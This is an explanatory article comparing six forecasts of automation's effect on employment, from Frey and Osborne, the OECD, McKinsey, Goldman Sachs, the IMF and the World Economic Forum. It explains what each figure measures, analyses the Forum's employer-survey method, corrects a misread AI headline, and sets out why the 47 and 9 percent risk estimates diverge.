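# World Economic Forum job forecasts compared with the Frey–Osborne, OECD, McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and IMF estimates

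## What the six figures count

Forecasts of automation and employment estimate how new technology, most recently artificial intelligence (AI), will change the amount and kind of paid work people do. Most of the numbers in public debate come from six forecasts, produced by two Oxford researchers, the OECD, the consultancy McKinsey, the bank Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Economic Forum. Most of the six measure different things, though people often quote them as rival answers to one question.

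The oldest of the six figures comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations that computers and robots could take over within "perhaps a decade or two". *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) put the automatable share of jobs at 9 percent, averaged across 21 countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. That figure is usually attributed to the OECD, although the OECD asks readers not to report its working papers as its official view.

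McKinsey's research arm estimated in 2017 that as many as 800 million workers worldwide could lose their jobs to automation by 2030, or some 400 million if it spreads less rapidly, according to Bloomberg's *Robots Are Coming for Jobs of as Many as 800 Million Worldwide* (2017). The 400 million is a midpoint, as People Matters' *Seventy five to 375 million will need to learn new skills* explains, so the popular range of "400 to 800 million" runs from McKinsey's middle case to its fastest and leaves out the slower half.

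Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs looked only at generative AI, which produces text and images, in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). They wrote that generative AI "could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation" (quoted in ETCentric's *300M Global Workers May See Jobs Impacted by AI*, 2023). In January 2024, IMF staff estimated that almost 40 percent of employment worldwide has high exposure to AI.

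The World Economic Forum published its newest forecast, *The Future of Jobs Report 2027*, on 3 December 2026. Employers expect 217 million new jobs and the loss of 128 million by 2032, a net gain of 89 million. The previous edition, *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, gave 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. An undated mention of "the Forum's forecast" may refer to either edition.

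### Units and terms

An occupation is a category of work, such as bookkeeping clerk. A job is one worker's position, so two bookkeeping clerks hold two jobs in the same occupation. A task is a single activity within a job, such as checking invoices. Jobs in the same occupation can involve very different tasks. One bookkeeping clerk may work alone checking invoices, while another spends the morning on the phone to suppliers.

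Some estimates count work instead of people, in full-time equivalents. One full-time equivalent is the amount of work in one full-time job. If software takes over a tenth of the work of each of ten full-time clerks, that is one full-time equivalent, though all ten clerks may still be employed.

Automatability is how far existing or expected technology could do the work, whether or not anyone adopts it. Exposure is a looser idea: the overlap between what AI can do and what a job involves. It covers workers AI would help as well as those it would replace. Displacement is the gross number of jobs that disappear, before new ones are added. Net change is jobs created minus jobs displaced. Estimates of automatability and exposure don't count jobs lost or gained, so they are neither gross nor net.

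| Publisher | Year | Headline figure | Unit | Region | Horizon | Causes covered | Gross, net or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford (Frey and Osborne) | 2013 | 47 percent at high risk | Jobs, sorted by whole occupation | United States | "Perhaps a decade or two" | Machine learning and mobile robotics | Neither |
| OECD (Arntz and colleagues) | 2016 | 9 percent at high risk | Jobs, scored worker by worker | 21 OECD countries | No date of its own | As for Frey and Osborne | Neither |
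| McKinsey | 2017 | 400 million to 800 million displaced | Workers, worked out from hours | World, from a study of 46 countries | 2030 | Automation, including robots | Gross |
| Goldman Sachs (Hatzius and colleagues) | 2023 | 300 million exposed to automation | Full-time equivalents | World, extrapolated from the US and Europe | No date | Generative AI | Neither |
| IMF | 2024 | 40 percent exposed | Jobs, sorted by occupation | World | No date | AI | Neither |
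| World Economic Forum | 2026 | 217 million created, 128 million displaced, 89 million more overall | Jobs | World, from employers in 55 economies | 2032 | Five broad forces, of which technology is one | Gross and net |

Turning the millions into percentages does not make them comparable. Bloomberg put McKinsey's 800 million at more than a fifth of the global labour force, but that figure comes from McKinsey's fastest scenario for 2030. Goldman Sachs's economists thought AI could automate 18 percent of work worldwide, at no particular date, according to RTTNews' *Generative AI Could Impact 300 Mln Jobs*. The Forum gives its net gain of 89 million as 6 percent of today's employment, which makes its 128 million displaced jobs roughly 9 percent. Those are the jobs employers expect to be displaced by 2032, for any of several reasons. Because the three percentages measure different things, they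 are not high, middle and low forecasts of the same outcome, and they could all turn out to be right.

### From a capable machine to a lost job

Several things have to happen before anyone loses a job to a technical advance. The technology must be able to do a task, and a firm must adopt it. The firm will then need fewer workers for that task, unless its sales grow enough to make up the difference. It may cut a job, or it may keep the worker and fill the freed hours with other work. Meanwhile, other jobs may appear at the same firm or elsewhere.

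Frey and Osborne estimated only what the technology could do, and wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They listed reasons why adoption might lag. Where labour is cheap, a machine may not pay for itself. Cotton spinning at first switched to machinery only in Britain, where wages were much higher relative to the price of capital than elsewhere. Resistance can also stop a project, as it did in 2011, when the British government scrapped a £12.7 billion scheme for electronic patient records after doctors opposed it.

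Arntz and colleagues made the same point with a 2015 survey of German firms. Only 18 percent knew of "Industrie 4.0", the government's programme for digitising and connecting industry, and only 4 percent had started such a project or were about to. The survey covers one country early in one programme, so it doesn't measure how fast firms adopt technology in general, but it shows how wide the gap can be between the technology available and the technology in use.

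A job may survive even after an employer adopts the technology. Most of the adjustment to earlier waves of computers took place within occupations, according to research that Arntz and colleagues cite, as workers spent less time on routine tasks and more on tasks that the machines complemented. Arntz and colleagues expected this shift to be difficult for people with few qualifications, who do more of the automatable work and may lack the skills for the tasks that replace it.

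Technology can also create jobs. People are needed to build and sell it, firms that use it can cut their prices and sell more, and workers who become more productive may earn and spend more. One study cited by Arntz and colleagues used a model to estimate that computerisation added a net 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. Computers mostly took over routine work in that period, so we can't infer from the estimate what will happen when AI does non-routine work. But it shows why a high automatable share need not mean falling employment.

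The six estimates measure different stages of this sequence. Four of them (Frey and Osborne's, the OECD paper's, Goldman Sachs's and the IMF's) measure what technology could do or how far it overlaps with people's work. McKinsey adds assumptions about how fast firms will adopt the technology to estimate the number of displaced workers. The Forum asks employers how they expect their workforces to change, for any reason, and scales up the answers.

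### An economy of 100 workers

An invented economy shows how much the choice of unit matters. It has 100 full-time workers, of whom 60 are clerks and 40 are nurses. Existing technology could do the work that takes up 80 percent of the hours of each of 12 clerks, who mostly enter data. The share is 55 percent for each of the other 48 clerks, who also deal with customers, and 10 percent for each nurse.

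A researcher who works by occupation asks experts whether machines could do clerical work. The experts read a typical job description and label the occupation automatable, so the researcher counts all 60 clerks, or 60 percent of jobs, as at risk.

Another researcher has data on each worker and counts only those who could have more than 70 percent of their hours automated. Only the 12 data-entry clerks meet that threshold, so the estimate is 12 percent.

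An economist who counts hours adds up the automatable part of everyone's work:

12 × 0.80 + 48 × 0.55 + 40 × 0.10 = 9.6 + 26.4 + 4.0 = 40 full-time equivalents.

The technology and the workers are the same in all three counts. The 12 percent is also sensitive to the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 50 percent raises the figure to 60 percent, because the 48 clerks who deal with customers also pass, while the count of hours stays at 40.

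Those 40 full-time equivalents are spread over all 100 workers, and 4 of the 40 come from nurses, none of whom is close to losing a job. Goldman Sachs's 300 million is likewise a number of full-time equivalents, not people. ETCentric's headline changed it to "300M Global Workers", although the article kept the word "equivalent" and reported that up to two-thirds of jobs in the US and Europe could be at least partly automated. The technology would affect far more than 300 million workers, and the figure does not estimate how many of them would lose their jobs.

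If firms adopt half of the technology by some date, they need 20 fewer full-time equivalents of human work. McKinsey makes roughly this kind of adjustment for adoption. An exposure count like the IMF's would include the 60 clerks, and perhaps the nurses if the threshold were low enough, without separating those AI would assist from those it would replace.

If someone asked the employers, they would report plans to cut 5 posts and add 8, a net gain of 3. The 5 may be so far below the 40 because the software is expensive, or because the clerks will have other work to do. The 8 may be nursing posts for an ageing population and have nothing to do with software. A newspaper could correctly report 60 percent, 12 percent, 40, 5 or plus 3 for this economy, as long as it stated the unit.

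The example is stylised and differs from the real papers in one important way. The 70 percent that Frey and Osborne and Arntz and colleagues use to define "high risk" is a modelled score, not a share of hours. A Frey and Osborne score of 0.7 means that their statistical model estimates a 70 percent chance that the whole occupation is automatable. Arntz and colleagues predict the same kind of score for each worker. Frey and Osborne also meant to label an occupation automatable only if machines could do all of its tasks, and the invented clerks' occupation would not strictly meet that test.

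### A misread headline

On 4 December 2026, the day after the Forum published its new report, the Indian news agency IANS sent out a story titled *AI to create 217 million jobs, displace 128 million workers by 2032* (2026). The title wrongly attributed both totals to AI, though the text correctly gave them as what employers expect and did not attribute them to AI. Two hours later, The Avenue Mail published a story with the same title (2026), and its opening sentence also attributed both totals to AI.

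The totals cover five macrotrends, the Forum's word for the broad forces that employers expect to alter jobs: technological transformation, geopolitics and geoeconomics, the macroeconomic environment, demographic change, and climate and energy. AI is one trend within technological transformation. Gibson (2026) reports in *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* that AI accounts for about 19 million of the jobs created and 18 million of those displaced. The headline therefore overstated AI's part in job creation about elevenfold and in displacement about sevenfold.

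The error is largest in the net figure. The Avenue Mail credited the AI shift with the whole gain of 89 million jobs, although employers' answers imply almost no net change from AI. Euronews' *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026) had reported this correctly the day before. The Avenue Mail's reading would even make AI responsible for the report's biggest single gain, 12 million more agricultural workers.

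The headline also changed the unit from jobs to workers. The Forum counts displaced jobs, which do not always mean displaced workers. If a shop eliminates a cashier's post when the cashier retires, the job disappears without anyone being dismissed.

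## How the World Economic Forum turns employers' expectations into job counts

Executives estimate percentages for their own firms, and the World Economic Forum averages these and multiplies the averages by official counts of employees. *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), the Forum's previous edition, describes the steps in its appendix.

### From a questionnaire to a world total

For that edition, the Forum surveyed chief executives and heads of personnel, training and strategy between May and September 2024. It asked partner organisations, such as business schools and employers' associations, to approach the largest companies in their countries, with a threshold of 500 employees. The final sample had 1,043 responses from firms in 22 industries and 55 economies that together employ more than 14.1 million people.

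Each respondent sorted roles, the Forum's word for occupations, into four groups of up to five: main roles that would grow over the next five years, those that would shrink, those that would hold steady, and roles that were still small but strategically important and growing. The respondent then estimated each group's share of the firm's staff and how much the growing and shrinking groups would change. The percentages therefore seem to apply to whole groups, so an executive who put cashiers and secretaries in the shrinking group would have given one rate of decline for both.

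The Forum next worked out a rate for each role across all the firms that had named it. It averaged the growth that some firms expected and the decline that others expected, counted stable roles as zero, and weighted the results by the number of firms and the share of staff. Suppose 100 firms name cashiers, who make up the same share of staff at each. Twenty firms expect growth averaging 10 percent, 50 expect a decline averaging 30 percent, and 30 expect no change:

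(20 × 10 − 50 × 30 + 30 × 0) ÷ 100 = −13 percent.

In this result, growth adds 2 percentage points and decline subtracts 15. If the world had 40 million cashiers, 0.8 million jobs would be created and 6 million displaced, a net loss of 5.2 million.

The real head counts come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour. They are only approximate, because the ILO counts employees in broad categories that the Forum had to match to its own narrower roles, and the ILO's figures by occupation leave out China. The Forum filled that gap by assuming that China has the same mix of occupations as the rest of the world, which raised the total from 2.18 billion employees to 2.76 billion. The Forum therefore assumed the occupations of about a fifth of the employees it counted.

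The survey produced enough answers only for roles that employ 1.18 billion of those people, or 43 percent. The totals leave out any jobs created or lost in the roles that employ the other 1.58 billion.

The Forum also excludes informal work and small businesses from the survey, but the appendix contains no step that removes small firms' staff from the ILO counts. The Forum therefore seems to apply the rate of growth or decline that large retailers expect to assistants in family-run shops too.

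The jobs chapter of *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* puts the 170 million new jobs at 14 percent of "today's total employment". That is correct for the 1.18 billion jobs covered, but the share would be 6 percent if it were calculated from all 2.76 billion employees.

### The 2027 results

The newest edition has a larger sample. The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers, in 28 industries and, as before, 55 economies. It used their answers to derive its totals for 2032, including the net gain of 89 million jobs.

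Very large occupations dominate these totals because the Forum multiplies each percentage by the number of workers in that occupation. Employers expect technology and energy roles to grow fastest, but those roles start small. After agriculture, the largest gains in number of jobs are 10 million for construction workers and 8 million for nurses, Gibson reports. Cashiers lose 11 million jobs, and stock-keeping clerks and administrative assistants lose 5 million each. Web developer jobs fall by 22 percent, but there are too few of them to change the world total much.

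Growing working-age populations have the largest net effect of any trend, a gain of 11.2 million jobs, although only 24 percent of employers picked them as a key trend. The effect is probably so large because employers linked the trend to occupations with very many workers. AI has a net effect of 0.4 million jobs, although 60 percent of employers expect it to affect their organisation's growth.

### The part that employers attribute to AI

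The 0.4 million is the difference between about 19 million jobs created and about 18 million displaced. The rounded figures differ by 1 million, but the unrounded ones can differ by only 0.4 million. A 3 percent error in either total would be enough to turn the net gain into a loss.

In the 2025 edition, the corresponding figures were 11 million created and 9 million displaced. Expected displacement has therefore doubled in two years. Part of the increase comes from a larger base, since the 2027 totals appear to cover more jobs. Dividing by the number of covered jobs corrects for that. For 2025 the calculation is simple:

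9 million ÷ 1,180 million = 0.8 percent.

The Forum's key findings for 2027 give no base, but they equate the 89 million net gain with 6 percent of employment. Kitson (2026), in *Global labour market to grow by 89m jobs by 2032*, describes the 6 percent as growth "across the sectors analysed", which suggests that the base is again the covered jobs. On that assumption:

89 million ÷ 0.06 = about 1,480 million covered jobs

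18 million ÷ 1,480 million = 1.2 percent.

The 6 percent could be anything from 5.5 to 6.5 before rounding, so the base could be between about 1.37 and 1.62 billion and the AI share between 1.1 and 1.3 percent. Even the lowest of these shares is an increase from 0.8 percent. However, the category may have changed, because the 2025 figures covered "AI and information processing" technologies, while the 2027 figures cover AI. If the new category is narrower, the comparison understates the increase.

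Even 1.2 percent over five years is small compared with how widely employers expect to use AI. According to Gibson, they expect it to be used in 79 percent of roles and to raise productivity in more than half. Most employers evidently expect to keep these jobs but change the work involved.

The AI share also depends on how executives explain a job loss. The survey asked them which trends were driving growth and decline, and a shrinking role often has several causes. In the 2025 edition, the main reasons for the decline of clerical roles were wider digital access, AI and robots. A shop that installs self-service tills may be using all three. The 2025 appendix doesn't explain how the Forum divided a loss among several causes. It lists a further 9 million displaced jobs under digital access, and some of these might reasonably belong to AI.

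### Farmworkers and the net gain

The net gains forecast in two successive editions, 78 million jobs and then 89 million, are similar in size but very different in makeup. "Farmworkers, Labourers, and Other Agricultural Workers", a role that employed more than 200 million people, accounted for 35 million of the 78 million, or 45 percent. Employers gave efforts to cut carbon emissions and adapt to climate change as the main reasons for the role's growth.

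At that size, each percentage point of expected growth adds at least 2 million jobs to the world total. The Forum's forecast of 35 million more jobs implies growth of up to 17 percent. The Forum applied a growth rate from large formal employers to an industry with many small or family-run farms, which makes the largest single item in its 2025 forecast one of the least reliable.

The 2027 edition forecasts 12 million more "agricultural workers". This may be a shorter name for the same role, or the Forum may have redrawn the category. The key findings do not define the term, so we can't be sure that employers have cut their expectations by 23 million. If the categories match, the forecast net gain outside farming rose from 43 million to 77 million. Otherwise, the two net totals are even harder to compare.

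The robotics forecasts are another reason for caution. In 2025, employers expected robots and autonomous systems to cause a net loss of 5 million jobs, the largest of any category. In 2027, Kitson reports, employers expect automation and robotics to add almost 2 million. Employers may have learned something about robots in the meantime, but a forecast that changes from a loss to a gain within two years is a weak guide to a five-year period.

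### Earlier editions

The Forum has changed its method so often that the net figures do not form a series.

| Edition | Forecast for | Created | Displaced | Net | Jobs the totals represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2022 | 133 million | 75 million | +58 million | Large firms outside agriculture, 20 economies |
| 2020 | 2025 | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million | 15 industries, 26 economies |
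| 2023 | 2027 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million | 673 million employees |
| 2025 | 2030 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million | 1.18 billion employees |
| 2027 | 2032 | 217 million | 128 million | +89 million | About 1.5 billion, inferred |

The scaling-up is easiest to see in the 2018 figures. The surveyed companies expected to lose 984,000 jobs and gain 1.74 million, according to the World Economic Forum's *Machines will do more tasks than humans by 2025* (2018). The published totals are about 76 times as large. The Forum's *Future of Jobs 2018* (2018) presented them as "one set of estimates" from a range, but most retellings leave out the range.

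In the 2020 forecast, scaling the survey answers up to world totals may have turned a net loss of jobs into a net gain. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020) records that the surveyed employers expected redundant roles to shrink from 15.4 to 9 percent of their staff and emerging roles to grow from 7.8 to 13.5 percent. The fall of 6.4 percentage points was larger than the rise of 5.7, yet the world totals showed a net gain of 12 million jobs. Growth in the firms' total staff could explain the reversal. The weights given to different industries and countries could also explain it, in which case the net gain came from the scaling-up.

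The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report* (2023) forecast a net loss of jobs, the second since the series began. It covered 673 million employees out of an ILO total of 820 million, according to a copy of the Forum's method appendix. Respondents sorted up to three roles into each of six groups. Two years later, the Forum had changed the grouping, used an ILO total more than three times as large and covered 75 percent more jobs. A different mix of occupations can turn a net loss into a net gain, which a larger base can't do by itself.

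Percentages remove some of the effect of the changing base. The expected net change was −2 percent of covered jobs in 2023, +7 percent in 2025 and +6 percent in 2027. Created and displaced jobs together came to 23 percent in 2023, 22 percent in 2025 and, on the inferred base, about 23 percent in 2027. This total has hardly changed, but the net change, which makes the headlines, has varied much more.

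The forecasts have also been fairly consistent about which occupations will grow or decline. All four editions up to 2023 listed data entry clerks, secretaries and payroll clerks as declining, and data analysts and AI specialists as growing, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jobs outlook*, a chapter of the 2023 edition. One exception is graphic design, which employers in 2023 expected to grow moderately but which by 2025 was just outside the ten fastest-declining roles. The Forum suggested that generative AI's growing ability to do knowledge work might explain the change.

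Two of the forecasts have reached their end dates, the 2018 edition's in 2022 and the 2020 edition's in 2025, but ordinary employment statistics are not enough to check either properly. Both editions tied their totals to a shift in the division of labour between humans and machines, while statistical agencies count the people working in each occupation, whatever caused the number to change. The 2018 forecast also covered only large firms outside agriculture, and the covid-19 pandemic disrupted employment partway through its period.

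Later editions will be somewhat easier to check, because the Forum ties each role to an ILO category. In 2032 someone could compare the change in the number of cashiers with the expected loss of 11 million. That would test the net change for cashiers but not the gross figures, since a head count shows only the balance. A better test would compare the sampled firms' predictions with their own later payrolls.

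### Should anyone ask employers?

Statisticians would object first to the sample. The Forum recruits firms through its own network and its partners, not at random, and its 2025 appendix gives no response rate or margin of error. More than half of the firms operated in several economies, and each could count itself towards as many as ten, so one executive's answer could appear in ten countries' results. The averages also appear to give a company of 500 people the same weight as one of 500,000. Executives answered the questions, so the effective sample is about 1,500 people, not the 24 million workers at their firms.

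Scaling up from large firms adds a bias that more responses would not remove. For example, a supermarket chain may plan to hire because it expects to take customers from corner shops. Those shops are too small to take part in the survey, so it misses their losses, and the Forum applies the chain's growth rate to their staff as well. The survey also misses start-ups that do not exist yet, which pushes the error in the other direction for some occupations.

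The job counts also depend on how well executives can guess. An executive may know next year's hiring budget well but have little idea of the payroll in five years. Many will expect their own firm to do better than its rivals, and they can't all be right. Their answers about AI also go out of date quickly. The 2025 edition's estimate of 9 million jobs displaced by AI reflects what executives had seen of the technology by the summer of 2024.

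Employers' moods may also affect the totals. The net outlook turned positive between 2016 and 2018, and the Forum said at the time that this was because businesses had a better sense of the opportunities in new technology, WRAL TechWire reported. That change in employers' expectations need not have matched any change in what would happen to jobs.

The survey still contains information that studies of technical capability lack. Employers decide whether to buy a system, dismiss the people whose work it does, or hire anyone else. They also know about the union agreements, old software and impatient customers that can keep them from achieving a possible saving. The 2027 survey recorded plans that task descriptions could not have revealed. Nearly six in ten employers planned to redesign jobs so that workers perform different tasks, and a quarter expected to increase permanent hiring.

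Employers can also report the jobs they expect to add, which estimates of automatability and exposure leave out. The survey is useful evidence of what managers at large firms intend for particular occupations. The world totals deserve much less confidence because they depend heavily on the employment base, the mix of roles and a few very large occupations.

The Forum concedes part of this, warning in the 2025 jobs chapter that conclusions from the covered roles "should not be treated as comprehensive" and calling its method an "indicative extrapolation" in 2023. It was less careful in the press release for the 2025 edition, where it announced that disruption would equal "22% of jobs by 2030". That figure applies only to the 1.18 billion jobs covered.

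## Why one method gave 47 percent and another 9 percent

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge whether machines could do each of 70 occupations, rather than surveying employers. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to almost the whole US economy, which gave the 47 percent figure. Arntz and colleagues started from that model's scores and arrived at 9 percent for the same country. Both figures rest on the same 70 judgements, so the gap comes from the later steps in each method.

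### Seventy labels and a classifier

The group worked from job descriptions in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of the tasks, skills and abilities each occupation requires. For each occupation, they considered whether anyone could specify its tasks precisely enough for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to do them, assuming the necessary data existed. An occupation got a 1 if they thought machines could do every task and a 0 if not. Frey and Osborne labelled only the 70 occupations they felt most sure about. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, count 37 ones among them. Accountants, taxi drivers and fast-food cooks got a 1, while surgeons, clergy and hairdressers got a 0.

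To score the remaining occupations, Frey and Osborne needed something they could measure. They argued that three "engineering bottlenecks" would keep machines out of some work for the next decade or two, and picked nine O*NET variables to represent them:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
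- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Most of these ratings describe the level of ability an occupation requires. Screwing in a light bulb, for example, requires a low level of manual dexterity, while open-heart surgery requires a high level.

A Gaussian process classifier then learned how the nine ratings related to the labels. This kind of model works by resemblance: it gives each occupation a score, *f*, that depends most on the labelled occupations with similar ratings. It also lets the ratings interact, so that persuasion, say, could matter a great deal in one kind of job and hardly at all in another. The logistic formula turns the score into a probability:

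P(automatable) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, 0.85 gives 70 percent and 4 gives 98 percent. An occupation that resembles none of the 70 gets a score near 0, and therefore a probability near 50 percent.

Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations this way. They included the original 70 because they thought some of their own labels might be wrong. For example, the group had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model classified them as automatable. In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), Osborne and Frey considered the model vindicated by a restaurant chain without waiters that opened in 2016. One chain shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, but it is weak evidence about the occupation as a whole.

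In 2010, 47 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a 70 percent probability of computerisation. Another 19 percent were in occupations with a probability between 30 and 70 percent, and 33 percent were in occupations with a probability below 30 percent.

Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half. Over 100 random splits, its average AUC (area under the curve) was 0.894. The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen one labelled 0, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A simpler linear model scored 0.827. These scores measure agreement with the group's opinions, not with later automation, so if the group was wrong about accountants, a classifier that repeats the mistake gets a better AUC.

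The 47 percent figure is based on the mix of jobs in 2010 and doesn't allow for new ones. Its horizon of "perhaps a decade or two" could end anywhere between 2023 and 2033. Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring occupations automated first, but a high probability doesn't mean an early date.

### Scores for individual workers

Arntz and colleagues objected that people in the same occupation do different tasks. They used PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which individual workers report what they do at work.

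Arntz and colleagues first had to match the Frey–Osborne scores to the American workers in the PIAAC survey. PIAAC gave only broad occupational groups for these workers, so several scores might apply to each person. The researchers gave each worker all the possible scores and ran a regression to estimate how the scores vary with the workers' tasks and traits. They used it to predict one score per worker, gave more weight to the possible score closest to that prediction, and ran the regression again. They repeated these steps until the weights settled.

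The regression used 25 measures of tasks, along with traits such as education, income, age and sex. Workers who spent more time influencing others, reading professional publications or programming had lower scores, while those who spent more time selling or working with their fingers or hands had higher scores. Arntz and colleagues then applied the same relationship to workers in all 21 countries, assuming that a given set of tasks is equally automatable everywhere. The high-risk share ranged from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Austria, Germany and Spain.

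The Frey–Osborne scores cluster near 0 and 100 percent. The OECD scores are closer to the middle, and only 9 percent of American workers scored 70 percent or higher. American workers still averaged 38 percent, so the 9 percent figure does not mean that most work cannot be automated.

Arntz and colleagues illustrated their argument with bookkeeping clerks, whom Frey and Osborne had scored at 98 percent. In another US survey, only 24 percent of these clerks could do their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, who had scored 92 percent, the share was 4 percent. Most of these workers therefore deal with other people, but that does not always protect a job. Cashiers deal with customers all day, and Frey and Osborne had already pointed out that self-service tills were replacing them.

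### Frey and Osborne's reply, and a third estimate

In their 2018 article, Osborne and Frey doubted that tasks vary enough within occupations to matter much. They argued that a cashier or a taxi driver does essentially the same job everywhere. Firms can also simplify the work to suit the machine, so variety in today's tasks may protect workers only until their jobs are redesigned. Farm labourers in 1900 did slightly different tasks depending on the soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. The 2013 paper gives a more modern example, in which the warehouse-robot maker Kiva Systems put bar-code stickers on the floor so that its robots could determine their location.

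They also criticized the use of personal traits. They wrote that, by this method, a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. In the published regression, being a woman lowers the score by less than 1 percentage point, but education has a much larger effect. If a worker with little education has a score of 50 percent, a highly educated worker who reports the same tasks and is otherwise identical has a score of about 38 percent. A driver's degree does not make a taxi harder to automate, although education may partly stand in for tasks that the survey missed.

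Frey and Osborne thought 47 percent looked reasonable given history. More than 40 percent of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and less than 2 percent are now. But that decline took a century, so it is a poor guide to change over a decade or two.

The reply also dealt with a third estimate, by Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), whose OECD working paper *Automation, skills use and training* put 14 percent of jobs across 32 countries at high risk. They too began with the 2013 expert labels, but they left out demographic traits and used Canadian PIAAC data, which identify occupations in much finer detail. Their estimates ranged from about 6 percent in Norway to about a third in Slovakia, with 10 percent for the United States.

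Osborne and Frey pointed out that the median job in this study had a 48 percent probability of automation, which is hard to reconcile with a reassuring headline. They also argued that their model was better at predicting labels withheld from it. But a higher AUC shows only that a model reproduces the experts' views more closely, not whether 47 or 14 percent is closer to the truth.

### Varied tasks or modelling choices?

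Arntz and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in the tasks done by workers in the same occupation. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), they estimated that 38 percent of US jobs were at risk when they ignored these differences and 9 percent when they allowed for them. By that estimate, the differences account for 29 of the 38 percentage points between the 47 and 9 percent figures.

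Coelli and Borland disagree. The PIAAC data they describe have only 39 occupational groups, and one group can contain both high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. Suppose two workers in a group report the same tasks, but Frey and Osborne scored one worker's occupation at 95 percent and the other's at 15 percent. A regression with the same inputs for both workers predicts about 55 percent for each. The average stays the same, but the number of high-risk workers falls from one to none, without any difference in tasks between workers in the same occupation. Coarse groups can't be the whole explanation, though, because Nedelkoska and Quintini used finer ones and still found a low share.

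The most direct comparison comes from Austria. In *The future of employment revisited*, Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) asked 35 experts from industry and machine learning whether technology would take over much of the characteristic work of common occupations within ten years. They used the answers to train two models. The first was trained on yes-or-no labels for only the 45 occupations on which at least three-quarters of the experts agreed. The second was trained on the average answer for each occupation, so a split vote counted as a middling score.

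| Estimate | Place | Tasks within an occupation | High-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | US | Treated as identical | 47 percent |
| *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* | US | Treated as identical | 38 percent |
| Arntz and colleagues | US | Vary | 9 percent |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | US | Vary | 10 percent |
| Lorenz and colleagues, yes-or-no labels | Austria | Vary | 45 percent |
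| Lorenz and colleagues, average answers | Austria | Treated as identical | 20 percent |
| Lorenz and colleagues, average answers | Austria | Vary | 12 percent |

Replacing the yes-or-no model lowered the Austrian share by 33 percentage points, from 45 to 12 percent. Allowing tasks to vary between workers lowered it by 8 points, from 20 to 12 percent. The yes-or-no model gave 45 percent even though it used each worker's own tasks, so allowing tasks to vary is not enough to produce a low figure.

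Lorenz and colleagues used a small sample, recruited much of it by word of mouth, and asked a looser question than the one in Oxford. But their study points to a limitation of the 2013 method. Frey and Osborne labelled only the occupations they felt sure about, which left the doubtful cases out of the training data. They later cited the clustering of their scores near 0 and 100 percent as a sign of the model's confidence, but some of that confidence probably came from leaving out the doubtful cases.

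The cut-off for counting a job as at risk enlarges the difference. According to Coelli and Borland, the Frey–Osborne scores put 64 percent of US jobs at risk with a cut-off of 50 percent and 31 percent with a cut-off of 90 percent. Nedelkoska and Quintini's result is even more sensitive, because a further 32 percent of jobs have risk scores between 50 and 70 percent. Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 50 percent would raise their headline figure from 14 to 46 percent, much as it did in the invented economy of 100 workers.

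Modelling choices and the cut-off therefore probably explain most of the gap between 47 and 9 percent. Varied tasks explain a smaller part, though the two US estimates of 38 and 9 percent suggest their share could be larger.

### Doubts about the labels

Any mistakes in the original 70 labels would affect all three headline estimates, and Coelli and Borland think there were serious ones. The O*NET task list for accountants and auditors includes interviewing workers, deciding the scope of investigations and recommending changes to management, yet the group judged that machines could do all of it. The group was also told to assume that data existed, which left out a large part of some jobs. Of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations it labelled as automatable, such as credit analysts and surveyors, 12 score average or higher on gathering information.

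The results also conflict with the theory of bottlenecks. If dexterity is hard to automate, occupations that demand more of it should have lower automation scores. Coelli and Borland found the opposite across 698 occupations. In Frey and Osborne's own data, manual dexterity ratings average 22 in low-risk occupations and 36 in high-risk ones. Jobs that need dexterity often need little originality or persuasion, which may be why the model scored them as automatable.

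### What happened to employment

If the scores contain useful information, employment should have grown more slowly in high-scoring occupations. Georgieff and Milanez tested this for Nedelkoska and Quintini's scores in the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021). Across 21 countries, employment grew between 2012 and 2019 by 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half. In this paper, "high risk" means the upper half of the ranking, not a score above 70 percent.

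The OECD called the scores good predictors of employment growth, which is fair on average but not for every occupation. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk but the second-fastest growth. Countries with more jobs at risk also did not have slower employment growth. The OECD suggests that automation may also have created jobs, though the recovery from the financial crisis accounts for some of the growth.

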